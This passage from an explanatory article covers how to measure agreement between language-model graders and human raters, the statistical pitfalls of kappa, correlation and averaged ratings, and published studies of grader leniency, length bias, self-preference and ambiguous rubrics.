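A Bland–Altman plot shows the errors one by one. Each answer is a point whose height is the difference *g* − *h* and whose horizontal position is the average of the two scores. The evaluator adds a line at the mean difference and two more at the limits of agreement:

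limits of agreement = mean difference ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the differences

About 95% of the differences should fall between these limits. *Statistical Methods Used to Test for Agreement of Medical Instruments* explains that this assumes the differences follow a bell curve and have the same mean and spread across the whole scale.

In Case B, the grader's scores have twice the variance of the examiner's, and the plot reveals this. The points lie at zero at both ends, below zero just left of the middle and above zero just right of it. *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* notes that such a trend appears when one list of scores is more spread out than the other.

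Case A is easier to misread. The limits are about 1.2 points either side of zero, but a tenth of the differences fall outside them, at 2 points, because 90 zeros and 10 large errors are far from normally distributed. Whole-number scores also overlap on the plot. The 90 correct scores in Case A form two dots and the 10 errors form another two, so the size of each dot should show how many answers it represents.

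### A different grader with the same weighted kappa

Now suppose a second grader marks the answers in Case B. It scores half of the answers at each level one point too high and the other half one point too low. Scores can't go below one or above five, so half of the ones and half of the fives get the correct score. This grader uses the whole scale and is never off by more than one point.

| Measure | Case A, grader using 1 and 5 | Case B, grader using 1 and 5 | Case B, grader off by one point |
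|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 90% | 40% | 20% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Pearson and Spearman correlation | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Intraclass correlation | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Limits of agreement | ±1.2 | ±2.1 | ±1.8 |
| Mean absolute error on human threes | 2 | 2 | 1 |

In Case B, weighted kappa, the intraclass correlation and mean absolute error do not distinguish the two graders. Exact agreement, unweighted kappa and correlation are all higher for the grader that never uses the middle of the scale. Yet an explanation of hash tables that deserves a 3 would get a 2 or a 4 from one grader and a 1 or a 5 from the other. A high weighted kappa or correlation is therefore no evidence that a grader can recognise a middling answer. In Case A, both are 0.95, but the grader misgrades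 every middling answer by two points.

### Human–human agreement as a yardstick

Human raters also disagree with each other, so evaluators usually have at least two people rate the same answers and measure their agreement in the same way. If two examiners reach a weighted kappa of 0.70 on the hash-table answers, a model that reaches 0.65 with each of them agrees with them nearly as much as they agree with each other. If the examiners reach 0.95, the same model agrees with them much less than they agree with each other.

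A grader can agree with human raters more closely than the raters agree with each other, although many researchers treat human–human agreement as an upper limit. Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues, for example, call the agreement among their instructors a "reliability ceiling". To see why a grader can exceed it, suppose that each human score is the true quality of the answer plus a random error, and that the errors are independent and of similar size. If two raters correlate with each other at *ρ*, a grader that measured quality perfectly would correlate with each of them at √*ρ*, because only the human's score would contain error. With *ρ* = 0.64, the grader would reach 0.80.

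Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, showed by simulation that a model can agree with raters more than they agree with each other. Two artificial raters sorted items into two classes with some randomness, and a statistical model learned from their labels. The raters agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.16, but the model agreed with them at about 0.35, because it always chose the more likely class while the raters sometimes chose the other one. The model needs access to most of the information that the raters use to have this advantage. When Richie and colleagues withheld an important piece of it, the model's agreement with the raters could fall below their agreement with each other.

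Averaging several raters changes the comparison again, because their random errors partly cancel. In the same simple model, one more human, no better than the rest, would correlate with the average of *m* raters at:

*ρ* × √[*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)]

If two individual raters correlate at *ρ* = 0.64, one more rater of the same quality should correlate at 0.73 with the average of three raters and at 0.79 with the average of sixteen. This rater would therefore seem to agree with the others more closely than they agree with one another. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) compares a grader's agreement with the average of 16 experts to the correlation between individual experts. It concludes that the grader follows expert opinion more consistently than the experts follow one another, but the same comparison would probably have favored a seventeenth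 expert too.

A fairer method compares each human with the average of the others, and the grader with the same averages. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) comes close to this, using scores from four people and a model on 168 images. The model's weighted kappa with the majority score was 0.73, against an average of 0.53 between pairs of people, which makes the model look far better. But the model's correlation with the average of all four people was 0.70, and each person's correlation with the average of the other three was between 0.59 and 0.66. The model's lead is much smaller on this measure, and it is slightly inflated because the model was compared with an average of four people rather than three.

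Human disagreement can also make a poor grader look good. When two people give an answer different scores, a third score, even a random one, agrees with them at least as well as they agree with each other. Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend separating items by how much the human raters agreed. They tested Claude 3 Sonnet on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, with five human labels per item. Across all the items in one set, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 between the model and the majority label, and 0.70 among the people. On the 58% of items where all five people agreed, the model's alpha was only 0.83.

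Human agreement is 1.00 on these items because only answers that all five people scored the same were included. A sixth person would probably not have matched every score either, so 1.00 is too high a standard for the model. The test still finds model errors that cannot be explained by disagreement among humans. On a five-point scale, the most informative answers are those that several people independently rated 3.

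Even a fair comparison with human examiners depends on their errors being mostly random. If examiners share a mistake, a grader that makes the same mistake will seem better than one that avoids it.

### Why "substantial" agreement settles nothing

Many papers describe their results with words such as "substantial", usually following some version of a scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977 based on their own opinion. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, notes that not all researchers accept the scale's thresholds. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) calls a weighted kappa from 0.60 up to 0.80 "substantial" and anything from 0.80 upwards "almost perfect". *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) reserves "substantial" for values above 0.70, so a weighted kappa of 0.65 would count as "substantial" only in the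 first of these two papers.

The grader in Case B has a weighted kappa of 0.80, which is "almost perfect" agreement on the scale in *Beyond Holistic Scores*, but an unweighted kappa of 0.25, which is only "fair".

Even if studies used the same terms, their agreement figures would be hard to compare, because the figures depend on the answers as well as the grader. The grader follows the same rule in Cases A and B, and its weighted kappa is higher in Case A (0.95) than in Case B (0.80) only because Case A contains more answers at the ends of the scale. Albatarni and Elsayed, in *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models*, show that the measure can mislead depending on the number of essays, the balance of scores and the width of the scale. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a similar problem with reliability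 coefficients, which rise when the answers differ more in quality. For such reasons, Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, advise against comparing kappas between studies except in broad terms.

The lowest possible value can also vary. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) notes that strongly negative values may be impossible with more than two raters, and argues that universal cut-offs for "good" or "poor" agreement are therefore inappropriate.

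### Reporting the whole table

An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by publishing the full table of human scores against grader scores, with a row and a column for every level. Geijer and colleagues suggest a frequency table or a heat map for ordinal ratings. Readers can calculate any of the measures above from such a table, and would easily notice an empty column for the score 3.

The evaluator should also report the error at each human score level *k*:

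error at level *k* = average of |*g* − *h*| over the answers that humans scored *k*

For the grader in Case B, the absolute errors at levels 1 to 5 are 0, 1, 2, 1 and 0, and the signed errors are 0, −1, 0, +1 and 0. The signed errors show that the grader scores twos too low and fours too high, but not that it misgrades threes, because those errors cancel. Both measures are therefore worth reporting. Averaging the absolute errors with equal weight for each level also keeps the common scores from hiding errors on the rare ones. In Case A, this raises the average error from 0.2 to 0.67 points.

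For graders that check a list of required elements, *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* recommends measuring how often the grader wrongly accepts each element and how often it wrongly rejects it.

Evaluators need enough answers at each rare score level to draw a conclusion about it. In Case A, the grader misgraded all ten threes, but a 95% confidence interval for its true failure rate on threes runs from about 69% to 100%. Evaluators can deliberately collect more middling answers, as long as they weight each group by its original share when calculating any overall figure. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* sampled images evenly across the model's scores and reports that skipping this reweighting would have distorted one estimate of the model's bias by more than 0.38 points.

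Errors in the human scores also affect the table. If only one person rated each answer, that person probably overrated some of the fives and underrated some of the ones. Even a perfect grader would then score the fives a little lower on average and the ones a little higher. To see how much of the error at each level comes from this, the evaluator can have a second person rate the same answers and make the same table for the two humans.

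## How closely graders match human raters on technical answers

In published tests, some graders agree with human raters about as well as the raters agree with each other, while others hardly agree with them at all. Agreement varies with the model, the rubric, the subject and the people whose ratings serve as the standard.

### Similar averages, different grades

In the first tests on SciEntsBank and Beetle, two standard collections of short student answers, GPT-4 did about as well as hand-engineered grading programs but worse than language models trained specifically for the task.

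Borges, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?*, tested GPT-4 as a grader on a wider range of answers. To find out how many courses a student could pass with ChatGPT's help, they collected 5,579 questions from 50 courses at EPFL, a technical university in Switzerland, and had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer them. GPT-4 also graded the answers to the 2,119 questions without answer options. In the prompt, they gave it the question, the course's own solution and the answer, and told it to be strict, assess accuracy and completeness, and then choose one of four grades: correct (1), almost correct (0.66), mostly incorrect (0.33) or wrong (0).

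To check this grader, 28 teaching staff from 11 of the courses graded 933 answers on the same scale. The answers came from two prompting methods, one in which the model reasoned step by step before answering and one in which it also had to criticise its first attempt.

| Answers | Staff's average (out of 100) | GPT-4's average (out of 100) | Same grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, step by step | 63.5 | 70.9 | 44.8% |
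| GPT-3.5, step by step | 57.7 | 60.2 | 35.8% |
| GPT-4, self-critical | 68.3 | 67.7 | 43.2% |
| GPT-3.5, self-critical | 56.7 | 58.4 | 34.4% |

GPT-4's average over the four groups was close to the staff's, at 2.75 points higher, but GPT-4 and the staff gave the same grade to only about 40% of the answers. Picking one of the four grades at random would match the staff 25% of the time. In a statistical physics course, GPT-4 gave GPT-3.5's self-critical answers an average of 39.9 points and the staff gave them 37.6, but their grades matched on only 19% of those answers.

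The averages were close partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. In this study, GPT-4 used the two middle grades far more often than the staff did, used the ends of the scale less, and rarely marked an answer wrong. If a grader lowers a correct answer to "almost correct" and raises a wrong one to "mostly incorrect", the average hardly changes, but both grades are off by one level.

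Some courses had much larger gaps. GPT-4 gave its own step-by-step answers in Software Engineering an average of 85.9, while the staff gave them 62.2. In Advanced Computer Architecture the averages were 74.9 and 50.4, so with a pass mark of 60, GPT-4 would pass the course under its own grading but fail under the staff's. In Mathematics of Data the staff graded higher, giving GPT-4's self-critical answers 94.5, while GPT-4 gave them 68.9.

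The choice of grader could also change which prompting method looks better. On average, the staff gave GPT-4's self-critical answers higher grades than its step-by-step answers, while GPT-4 as a grader gave the step-by-step answers higher grades. The 95% confidence interval for each average extends about 7 to 9 points either side, so neither preference is certain.

### One rubric or several separate checks

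Dev and colleagues, at the research organisation RAND, tested whether more elaborate prompting brings a grader closer to experts. They compared five methods:

1. In the single-rubric method, the model receives the question, the answer and a description of each score in one prompt, and returns a score.
2. In list-of-items grading, the model checks each required element in a separate call and returns 0 or 1. The program adds up the results.
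3. In criteria decomposition, another model first breaks the rubric into criteria and subcriteria, and an optimisation program gives each one a weight.
4. In metaprompting, a model rewrites the rubric in more detail before the grading starts.
5. In prompt optimisation, a program called DSPy searches for the instructions that produce the smallest error on practice answers.

Expert-scored answers are scarce, so the third and fifth methods used synthetic answers for training. GPT-4.1 wrote each answer to match a target score, and a second model, o4-mini, had to confirm that the answer merited that score.

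The graders were Claude 3.5 Haiku and four OpenAI models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the smaller "mini" version of each. None of the five is among the strongest models now. They scored material that experts had already scored: 235 school essays, 596 replies from language models to harmful requests, 48 long answers to specialist biology questions, and 70 records of AI agents attempting a technical task. Dev and colleagues measured normalised mean absolute error, so 0.10 means a grader was off by a tenth of the scale on average.

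The single rubric usually did best. On the replies to harmful requests, GPT-4.1's error was 0.098 with the single rubric, 0.235 with decomposed criteria and 0.436 with the rewritten rubric. On the essays, decomposition raised GPT-4o's error from 0.119 to 0.155 but made almost no difference to GPT-4.1's. The rewritten rubric did not increase most models' error on the essays. DSPy's prompts raised GPT-4o's error there to 0.333, which Dev and colleagues attribute to overfitting, meaning that the prompts were too closely fitted to the artificial answers to work on real ones.

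In DSPy's results on the agent records, four of the five models had identical average errors (0.188) and standard errors when compared with a baseline grader. This suggests a more basic failure, because the errors would match if all four models gave every record the same score.

Separate checks helped only some of the models, and only on the biology answers:

| Model | Biology, single rubric | Biology, separate checks | Agent records, single rubric | Agent records, separate checks |
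|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.038 | 0.086 |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.146 | 0.045 | 0.076 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.136 | 0.041 | 0.086 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 | 0.105 | 0.131 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 | 0.060 | 0.081 |

Each biology question had its own list of 1 to 22 required items. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle to apply many criteria at once, which fits the Zurich finding that GPT-4o-mini did well with one criterion at a time. Claude 3.5 Haiku came close to the larger models when it checked each item separately. But with only 48 answers, most differences in the biology columns are within the margin of error. On the agent records, separate checks made all five models less accurate.

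General-purpose models also beat Prometheus, a family of open models trained specifically to grade text. On the replies to harmful requests, a Prometheus model had an error of 0.346, more than twice that of any of the five models with the same single rubric. Specialized training had helped on the short answers in SciEntsBank and Beetle, but Prometheus's training didn't make up for its older, weaker base model.

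### Better than a nonexpert, perhaps

Three research assistants who had taken at most introductory college biology also scored the 48 biology answers with the same rubric. Measured against the average score from three biologists with doctorates, GPT-4.1 had an average error of 0.120 and the assistants 0.187. On a question with ten required items, GPT-4.1 would be off by 1.2 points on average and an assistant by 1.9.

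In a simple regression, GPT-4.1's error was 5.3 percentage points lower than the assistants', a statistically significant difference. When Dev and colleagues allowed for differences between individual graders, the gap shrank to 1.5 points with a standard error of 2.1, so it could easily be due to chance. It probably shrank because the assistants differed a good deal in accuracy, and a comparison with three people depends heavily on who they are.

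Dev and colleagues describe GPT-4.1 and the assistants as equally accurate on these answers, but the test was too small to establish this either. They calculated that it could reliably detect only differences of at least 8 points. The evidence is somewhat better for the essays, which three administrative assistants scored. GPT-4.1's error on the essays was 3 points below the assistants' 16%, and the difference remained significant after the same adjustment.

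All 48 biology answers came from Mistral-7B, a small open model from 2023. A stronger model would probably make fewer and subtler mistakes, which a grader that notices crude errors may miss. Nonexperts are also a low standard for a technical subject. The result supports replacing nonexpert raters with GPT-4.1 to save money, but a fourth biologist might well have come closer to the experts' average than either.

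### Harsh and lenient graders

*ChatGPT for automated grading of short answer questions in mechanical ventilation* (Jade and Yartsev, 2025) tested an OpenAI model as a grader on 557 answers from 215 students in a postgraduate medical course about machines that help critically ill patients breathe. Each answer had a mark out of 10 from a human expert. The model, which the paper calls both ChatGPT 4o and gpt-4-turbo, graded every answer in five separate sessions at a temperature of zero.

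The average mark across the five sessions was highly repeatable, with a reliability of 0.93 out of 1 (0.87 in the abstract). Based on the variance figures, a single session would have a reliability of only 0.71. The same answer's mark typically varied by about 1.3 points between sessions, by the same estimate, although no session was harsher overall than another.

Even the averaged marks agreed poorly with the expert's. The intraclass correlation was between 0.09 and 0.27, depending on the version, and 63% of the marks differed from the expert's by more than one point, which Jade and Yartsev consider too much for an important examination. The model also marked 1.34 points lower than the expert on average. Adding 1.34 points to every mark would still have left the agreement poor, because consistency, which ignores a constant bias, was only 0.27, compared with 0.20 for absolute agreement.

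The wording of the rubric seems to have contributed to the low agreement. Some questions came with a checklist of treatments, each worth a mark, while others asked for a judgement of quality, such as whether an answer was "strong" or "satisfactory". Absolute agreement averaged 0.20 for checklist items and 0.05 or less for items that called for analysis or evaluation. Jade and Yartsev had given the model a rubric meant for human experts, who could use their clinical experience to decide what "satisfactory" means. Agreement was poor even on the checklist items, though. Because only one expert marked the answers, nobody knows how well a second expert would have agreed with the first.

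GPT-4o was far too lenient a grader in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025). Three language models took the written part of a Polish examination for adjudicators of public procurement disputes, in which candidates draft a judgment on a case. The official jury marked the three judgments out of 100, with a pass mark of 50. GPT-4o then marked them using criteria from the examination's documents and the correct legal analysis.

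| Author of the judgment | Jury | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6, a small Polish model | 8 | 85 |

The jury failed all three answers, while GPT-4o passed them all with high marks. The jury's marks span 29 points and GPT-4o's span 5, so GPT-4o also missed most of the difference in quality, and subtracting a constant from its marks would not correct them. This failure occurred despite a detailed mark scheme and a reference analysis, but three answers are too few to show how often it happens.

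Language models can therefore be either harsh or lenient graders. GPT-4 was slightly lenient at EPFL even though it was prompted to be strict, while Claude Opus 5.5 was much harsher than the teaching assistants on the data science projects. Prompt wording can also affect the bias. Li and colleagues mention a grader in medical education that was lenient until it was told to mark more strictly. Evaluators need to measure the bias again for each combination of model, rubric and subject.

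### When the rubric is silent

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispute like the one over the hash-table answer. Three Thai bar examiners and 26 language models marked the same 15 law essays from 0 to 10, using the same question, official grading regulation and reference answer.

Krippendorff's alpha was 0.36 among the examiners and 0.77 among three of the leading models, Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro. Most of this gap came from three essays on one question. Each reached the correct conclusion by citing a general rule, but left out the exception that decides the case. The regulation gives 0 to 1 for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7 to 8 for one with good reasoning, but doesn't specify which range applies when a decisive provision is missing. One examiner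 gave these essays 1, 1 and 2. The other two gave them between 6 and 8, and the three models gave them between 5.5 and 7. On the remaining 12 essays, alpha was 0.73 among the examiners and 0.79 among the models.

In their written reasons, all three models identified the missing provision in all three essays. They differed from the strict examiner only in how much they lowered the score for the omission.

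In the larger group of 26 models, 22 also scored the three disputed essays close to the two lenient examiners, and three fell in between. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came near the strict examiner, on two of the three essays. Models may therefore apply an unclear rubric the same way as each other but differently from a qualified expert.

An evaluator who picks the grader that best matches a panel's average will usually adopt the majority's reading too. In this panel the majority was two people, and another three examiners might have favored the other reading. The evaluator can avoid this problem by specifying the intended reading in the rubric, as the hash-table prompt does with its cap of 2.

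All 26 models had the same prompt, but their agreement with the three examiners varied widely. The examiners' correlations with one another averaged 0.60. The models' correlations with the examiners averaged 0.68 for Claude 4.6 Opus, 0.73 for the smaller Gemini 3 Flash, and −0.07 for GPT-5.4 Mini. GPT-5.4 Mini gave high marks whenever the conclusion was right, even when it wrote in its reasons that the argument was wrong or incomplete.

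Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each of the 15 essays either 3.5 or 7.5, and neither score is at an end of the scale. Its written reasons were coherent legal analyses, so the problem was how it used the scale.

With only fifteen essays, the 95% confidence interval for the examiners' alpha is wide, from −0.09 to 0.71, and the exact figures would probably change with another set. The dispute over three essays is stronger evidence because its cause is visible in the regulation.

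### The range across studies, and the choice of raters

Health care offers a larger collection of comparisons. Li and colleagues reviewed 134 studies and compared 13 that report a correlation between a grader and human experts. The correlations range from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. Another group of 13 studies has agreement rates from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%, and ten studies have Cohen's kappas from 0.59 to 0.88, with a median of 0.78. These medians come from different sets of studies, so they don't describe one typical grader.

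Some of the variation in agreement comes from the task. GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.92 with those of human raters on a simulated examination of clinical skills, while GPT-4o's had a correlation of only 0.48 on the safety of counselling replies. Li and colleagues conclude that graders generally do better on narrow tasks with explicit rubrics than on open-ended ones, which matches the difference between checklist and evaluative items in the ventilation course.

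Results outside medicine are similar. In the Linux examination study, the best model had an intraclass correlation of 0.888 with the instructors, although agreement was lower on harder questions. The *GDPval* grader's agreement with experts came within five points of the experts' agreement with each other, but only in pairwise comparisons.

The choice of human standard can affect measured agreement as much as the choice of grader. In one study that Li and colleagues cite, a grader agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items, but with the majority of experts on only 51%. Matching at least one expert is much easier because, when experts disagree, the grader can match any of their judgments.

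The raters' expertise matters for the same reason. RAND's three research assistants were off by almost a fifth of the scale on average. If one of the less accurate assistants had supplied the only human scores, the comparison would have counted many of that person's mistakes as errors by GPT-4.1.

### Reference answers and subject knowledge

Graders usually agree more closely when they have a reference answer, as Lin's test with and without the official answers showed. In the Thai study, the reference answer named the decisive provision, and the leading models detected that it was missing.

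The Polish examination is the main counterexample. GPT-4o was given the correct legal analysis but still gave all three judgments 28 out of 30 for their use of legal provisions, while the jury gave all three 0. Comparing a long judgment with a reference is harder than comparing a number or a name, because a good judgment can have a different structure from the reference and a bad one can cite some of the same provisions. Recognising which differences matter requires knowledge of the subject.

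Akarajaradwong and colleagues could test whether a model that is good at a subject is also good at grading it, because eight of their 26 graders had taken the examination themselves. Examiners marked these models' essays along with those of 42 students, without knowing that any of the candidates were machines. The models scored between 8 and 20 out of 30. The researchers conclude that a model's score did not predict how strongly its own grading leaned towards the two lenient examiners over the strict one.

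Overall agreement with the examiners gives a different picture. The table shows the average of each model's correlations with the three examiners.

| Model | Examination result (out of 30) | Average correlation with the examiners |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 20 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 16 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Speciale | 12 | 0.30 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 11 | 0.48 |
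| GLM-5 | 9 | 0.55 |
| Minimax M2.5 | 9 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 8 | 0.49 |

The three models that did best as candidates also agreed most with the examiners as graders, and the correlation between the two columns is about 0.68. This suggests that subject knowledge helps a model grade, but eight models and 15 essays are too few to establish it. A model can score three disputed essays closer to the lenient examiners and still rank the other 12 badly.

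However, a model doesn't always need to be able to answer a question to grade answers to it. GPT-5.4 Pro earned 2 out of 10 on the first question of the examination, but as a grader with the reference answer, it belonged to the group of three models whose alpha on that question was 0.79, about the same as the examiners' 0.78.

A grader's knowledge can also be less reliable than its agreement with human raters suggests. Li and colleagues report that when Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts, its kappa with human annotators was 0.78 on the original concepts but 0.24 after researchers had altered them. Incorrect technical answers often differ from correct ones by a similarly small change to a familiar statement. For example, "a good hash function makes collisions impossible" would be true if "impossible" were replaced with "unlikely".

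### Length and fluency

A grader can miss poor reasoning in a well-written answer. In the Polish examination, GPT-4o gave two of the judgments 8 out of 10 for language, and the jury gave them 7. But for substance, GPT-4o gave the same judgments 80 and 82 out of 90, while the jury gave them 30 and 23. Karp and colleagues describe GPT-4o's comments as superficial and focused more on the surface of the text than on the law.

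People can make the same error. The jury admitted that the judgments had looked convincing at first glance. Unlike the models, it then read more closely, found that much of the reasoning was wrong, and changed its mind.

Li and colleagues found that language-model graders in several medical studies rewarded fluent writing despite factual errors, or mistook clear organisation for completeness. In one study of clinical summaries, the graders' scores in some cases correlated less well with experts' scores than those of BERTScore, an automatic measure.

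Fluent answers are often long. The EPFL staff noticed that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes wrote long answers that contained relevant material but never solved the problem, and compared this to students who write down everything they know, hoping to pick up marks. A grader that checks for required elements may reward such answers, because a longer answer has more chances to mention each element. A rubric that only adds points makes this worse, because it doesn't deduct any for false statements.

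These observations don't establish how many points length alone adds, because the long answers also differed from the short ones in content. An evaluator can measure this by adding true but unnecessary sentences to an answer and grading both versions. If adding a paragraph on the history of hashing to the hash-table answer raises its score from 2 to 3, the extra point is length bias. Comparing long and short answers from different respondents doesn't work as well, because people who know more also tend to write more.

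### Grading a related model

The grader may be the same language model that wrote the answer, or one from the same family. Li and colleagues warn that related models tend to learn from similar data and so have similar gaps in knowledge. A model could write that a good hash function rules out collisions, then accept the same error when grading. Self-preference, a grader's tendency to overrate its own or a related model's answers, can come from such shared errors or from a bias toward familiar phrasing.

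A high score for a related model is not enough to show self-preference, because the answer may deserve it. The evaluator needs human scores for comparison. If *g* is the grader's score and *h* the human score, then:

self-preference = average of (*g* − *h*) for the related model's answers − average of (*g* − *h*) for other models' answers

The EPFL results give a rough estimate of how much GPT-4 favors its own answers. GPT-4 scored its own answers 7.4 points higher than the staff did in one group and 0.6 points lower in the other, an average of 3.4 points higher. It scored GPT-3.5's answers 2.5 and 1.7 points higher than the staff did, an average of 2.1. The difference is 1.3 points out of 100, far too small to distinguish from chance with confidence intervals of 7 points or more. OpenAI made both models, so this comparison could also miss a preference for OpenAI's models in general.

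The Polish examination includes models from other developers. GPT-4o overrated GPT-4.1's written judgment by 51 points, Claude 4 Sonnet's by 60 and Bielik's by 77, so its own family benefited least. This doesn't rule out self-preference, because GPT-4o gave all three judgments nearly the same mark, so the one the jury marked lowest gained the most. But favoring its own family can't fully explain GPT-4o's leniency, and a grader from another company might not have been stricter.

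## What a five-point accuracy scale does to a rating

How closely a grader matches human raters also depends on the scale that both of them use. Many evaluators use a general accuracy scale that they can attach to any question, such as this one:

| Score | Description |
|---|---|
| 1 | Completely wrong |
| 2 | Mostly wrong |
| 3 | Partly right and partly wrong |
| 4 | Mostly right |
| 5 | Completely accurate |

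The prompt for the hash-table question capped the score at 2 if the answer made a false claim about slow lookups. A general scale has no such rule, so the grader has to decide how much the claim about collisions matters.

### Three defensible scores

The hash-table answer is mostly true but contains a false claim, so it can't earn a 1 or a 5. An examiner could defend a 2, 3 or 4.

One of the two examiners described earlier counted the correct elements and gave the answer a 4, while the other gave it a 2 because of the false claim. Splitting the answer into eight smaller claims also supports a 4, because six of them are true. A third examiner, who asks what a reader would believe afterwards, could give it a 3. That reader would know why lookup is usually fast but not when it is slow, so the answer misleads on half of the question.

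The three examiners would not disagree this way at the ends of the scale. A 5 means nothing is wrong and a 1 means nothing is right, so a rater can check either without deciding how much a mistake matters. For the levels in between, raters have to weigh true statements against false ones, and the descriptions don't include a way to do this. This may be one reason some graders rarely use the middle of a scale.

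### Problems with the middle levels

Suppose another respondent writes only that the hash function maps each key to a bucket, so the program searches just that bucket. This answer is all true, so it is "completely accurate" and earns a 5. But it leaves out three of the four required elements, so the rubric in the earlier prompt would give it a 2. A grader who tries to account for both accuracy and completeness might choose a 3, and a reader couldn't tell from that score whether the answer contained mistakes or omissions.

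Real rubrics mix qualities in the same way. For one question in the ventilation course that Jade and Yartsev studied, a "satisfactory" answer, worth half a mark, was simply correct. A "minimal" answer, worth a quarter, was incorrect, poorly structured or lacking in detail. A correct answer with little detail fits both descriptions, and it could earn the same quarter mark as a detailed but wrong one.

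Adverbs cause a separate problem. "Mostly right" could mean 55% or 95% right, and the rubric doesn't specify what to count. Better descriptions should help, although *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025) found that describing the middle levels made little difference. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B scored answers from 1 to 5 using detailed, hand-written criteria. Removing the criteria lowered GPT-4o's correlation with human scores from 0.666 to 0.591, and Llama's from 0.641 to 0.555. Keeping only the descriptions of 1 and 5 gave about the same correlation as keeping all five.

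The graders could have reached this result while misplacing middling answers, because correlation is largely insensitive to errors on answers near the human average, as Case B illustrated. Repeatability would not have revealed a problem either, since GPT-4o's scores across five runs agreed with each other at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.908 with the criteria and 0.909 without them.

Human raters often fill gaps in a rubric with unwritten conventions. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared three inexpensive language models and Jev, a classifier that returns only probabilities, with human raters on seven collections of texts scored on ordinal criteria. In all seven, the automated graders agreed more with each other than with the people. For essays by language learners, the average weighted kappa was 0.38 among the graders and 0.18 between the graders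 and the human ratings. On six of the seven collections, all four graders also gave lower scores on average than the human raters did. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that unwritten conventions could explain this. Their rounding may also have contributed, because they rounded up human averages that fell halfway between two levels, as 46.8% of the essay ratings did.

One collection contained long answers to questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. A rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user wrote the answer predicted the exact human rating 68.1% of the time. The three language models matched the human rating 65.0% to 71.6% of the time, and none differed significantly from the rule. A grader can therefore match human ratings of long answers exactly fairly often without distinguishing good explanations from bad ones from the same source.

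### Averages and unequal steps

Evaluators usually average the scores, which treats every step of the scale as equal, but the scale only puts the levels in order. If one student gets two 4s and another gets a 3 and a 5, both average 4. The first student did better if a 4 means a trivial slip and a 3 means a serious misunderstanding, but the second may have done better if a 4 still allows a serious error.

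Concrete descriptions make the levels clearer but don't make the steps equal. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, tested whether AI models could work out a hidden equation by querying a simulator. Each hidden equation was a published formula with new terms added, and a grader scored the model's proposal on five levels:

| Score | What the proposal recovers |
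|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing relevant, or the proposal is invalid |
| 0.25 | The relevant variables or the general trend |
| 0.5 | The published formula |
| 0.75 | The published formula and most of the added terms |
| 1 | The complete hidden equation |

A model can score 0.5 by recalling a formula from its training, but it has to discover something to score 0.75. That step is worth a quarter of a point, the same as the step from 0.25 to 0.5. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 0.50 over 118 problems. A model would get the same average if it gave the published formula every time and discovered nothing, or if it found the complete equation in half of the problems and scored zero on the rest.

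Averages also combine questions on which the same score means different things. A 3 makes no sense for a question that asks for a single date, but it may be the most common score for an explanation. The rubric in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), a study of Korean essays, has this problem within its 100-point total. It lists only the scores 0 and 10 for creative content, but 0, 5 and 10 for creative expression. A rater who kept to the listed scores could give a moderately creative essay a 5 for expression but would have to give it a 0 or a 10 for content.

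### Thirteen ranges for the same answers

Changing only the numerical range in a grading prompt can alter the rating. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*. They had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answer 2,284 questions on mathematics, science, programming, following instructions and general requests, then grade its own answers on thirteen numerical ranges. Some ranges were familiar, such as 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, and others were deliberately odd, such as 0.74 to 1.48.

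The prompt told the grader to judge correctness, completeness and quality and return one number within the range. It included a reference answer if one existed, but no description of any level. The answers, the instructions and the grading model stayed the same throughout. To compare the results, the researchers converted each score to a scale of 0 to 100:

converted score = 100 × (score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

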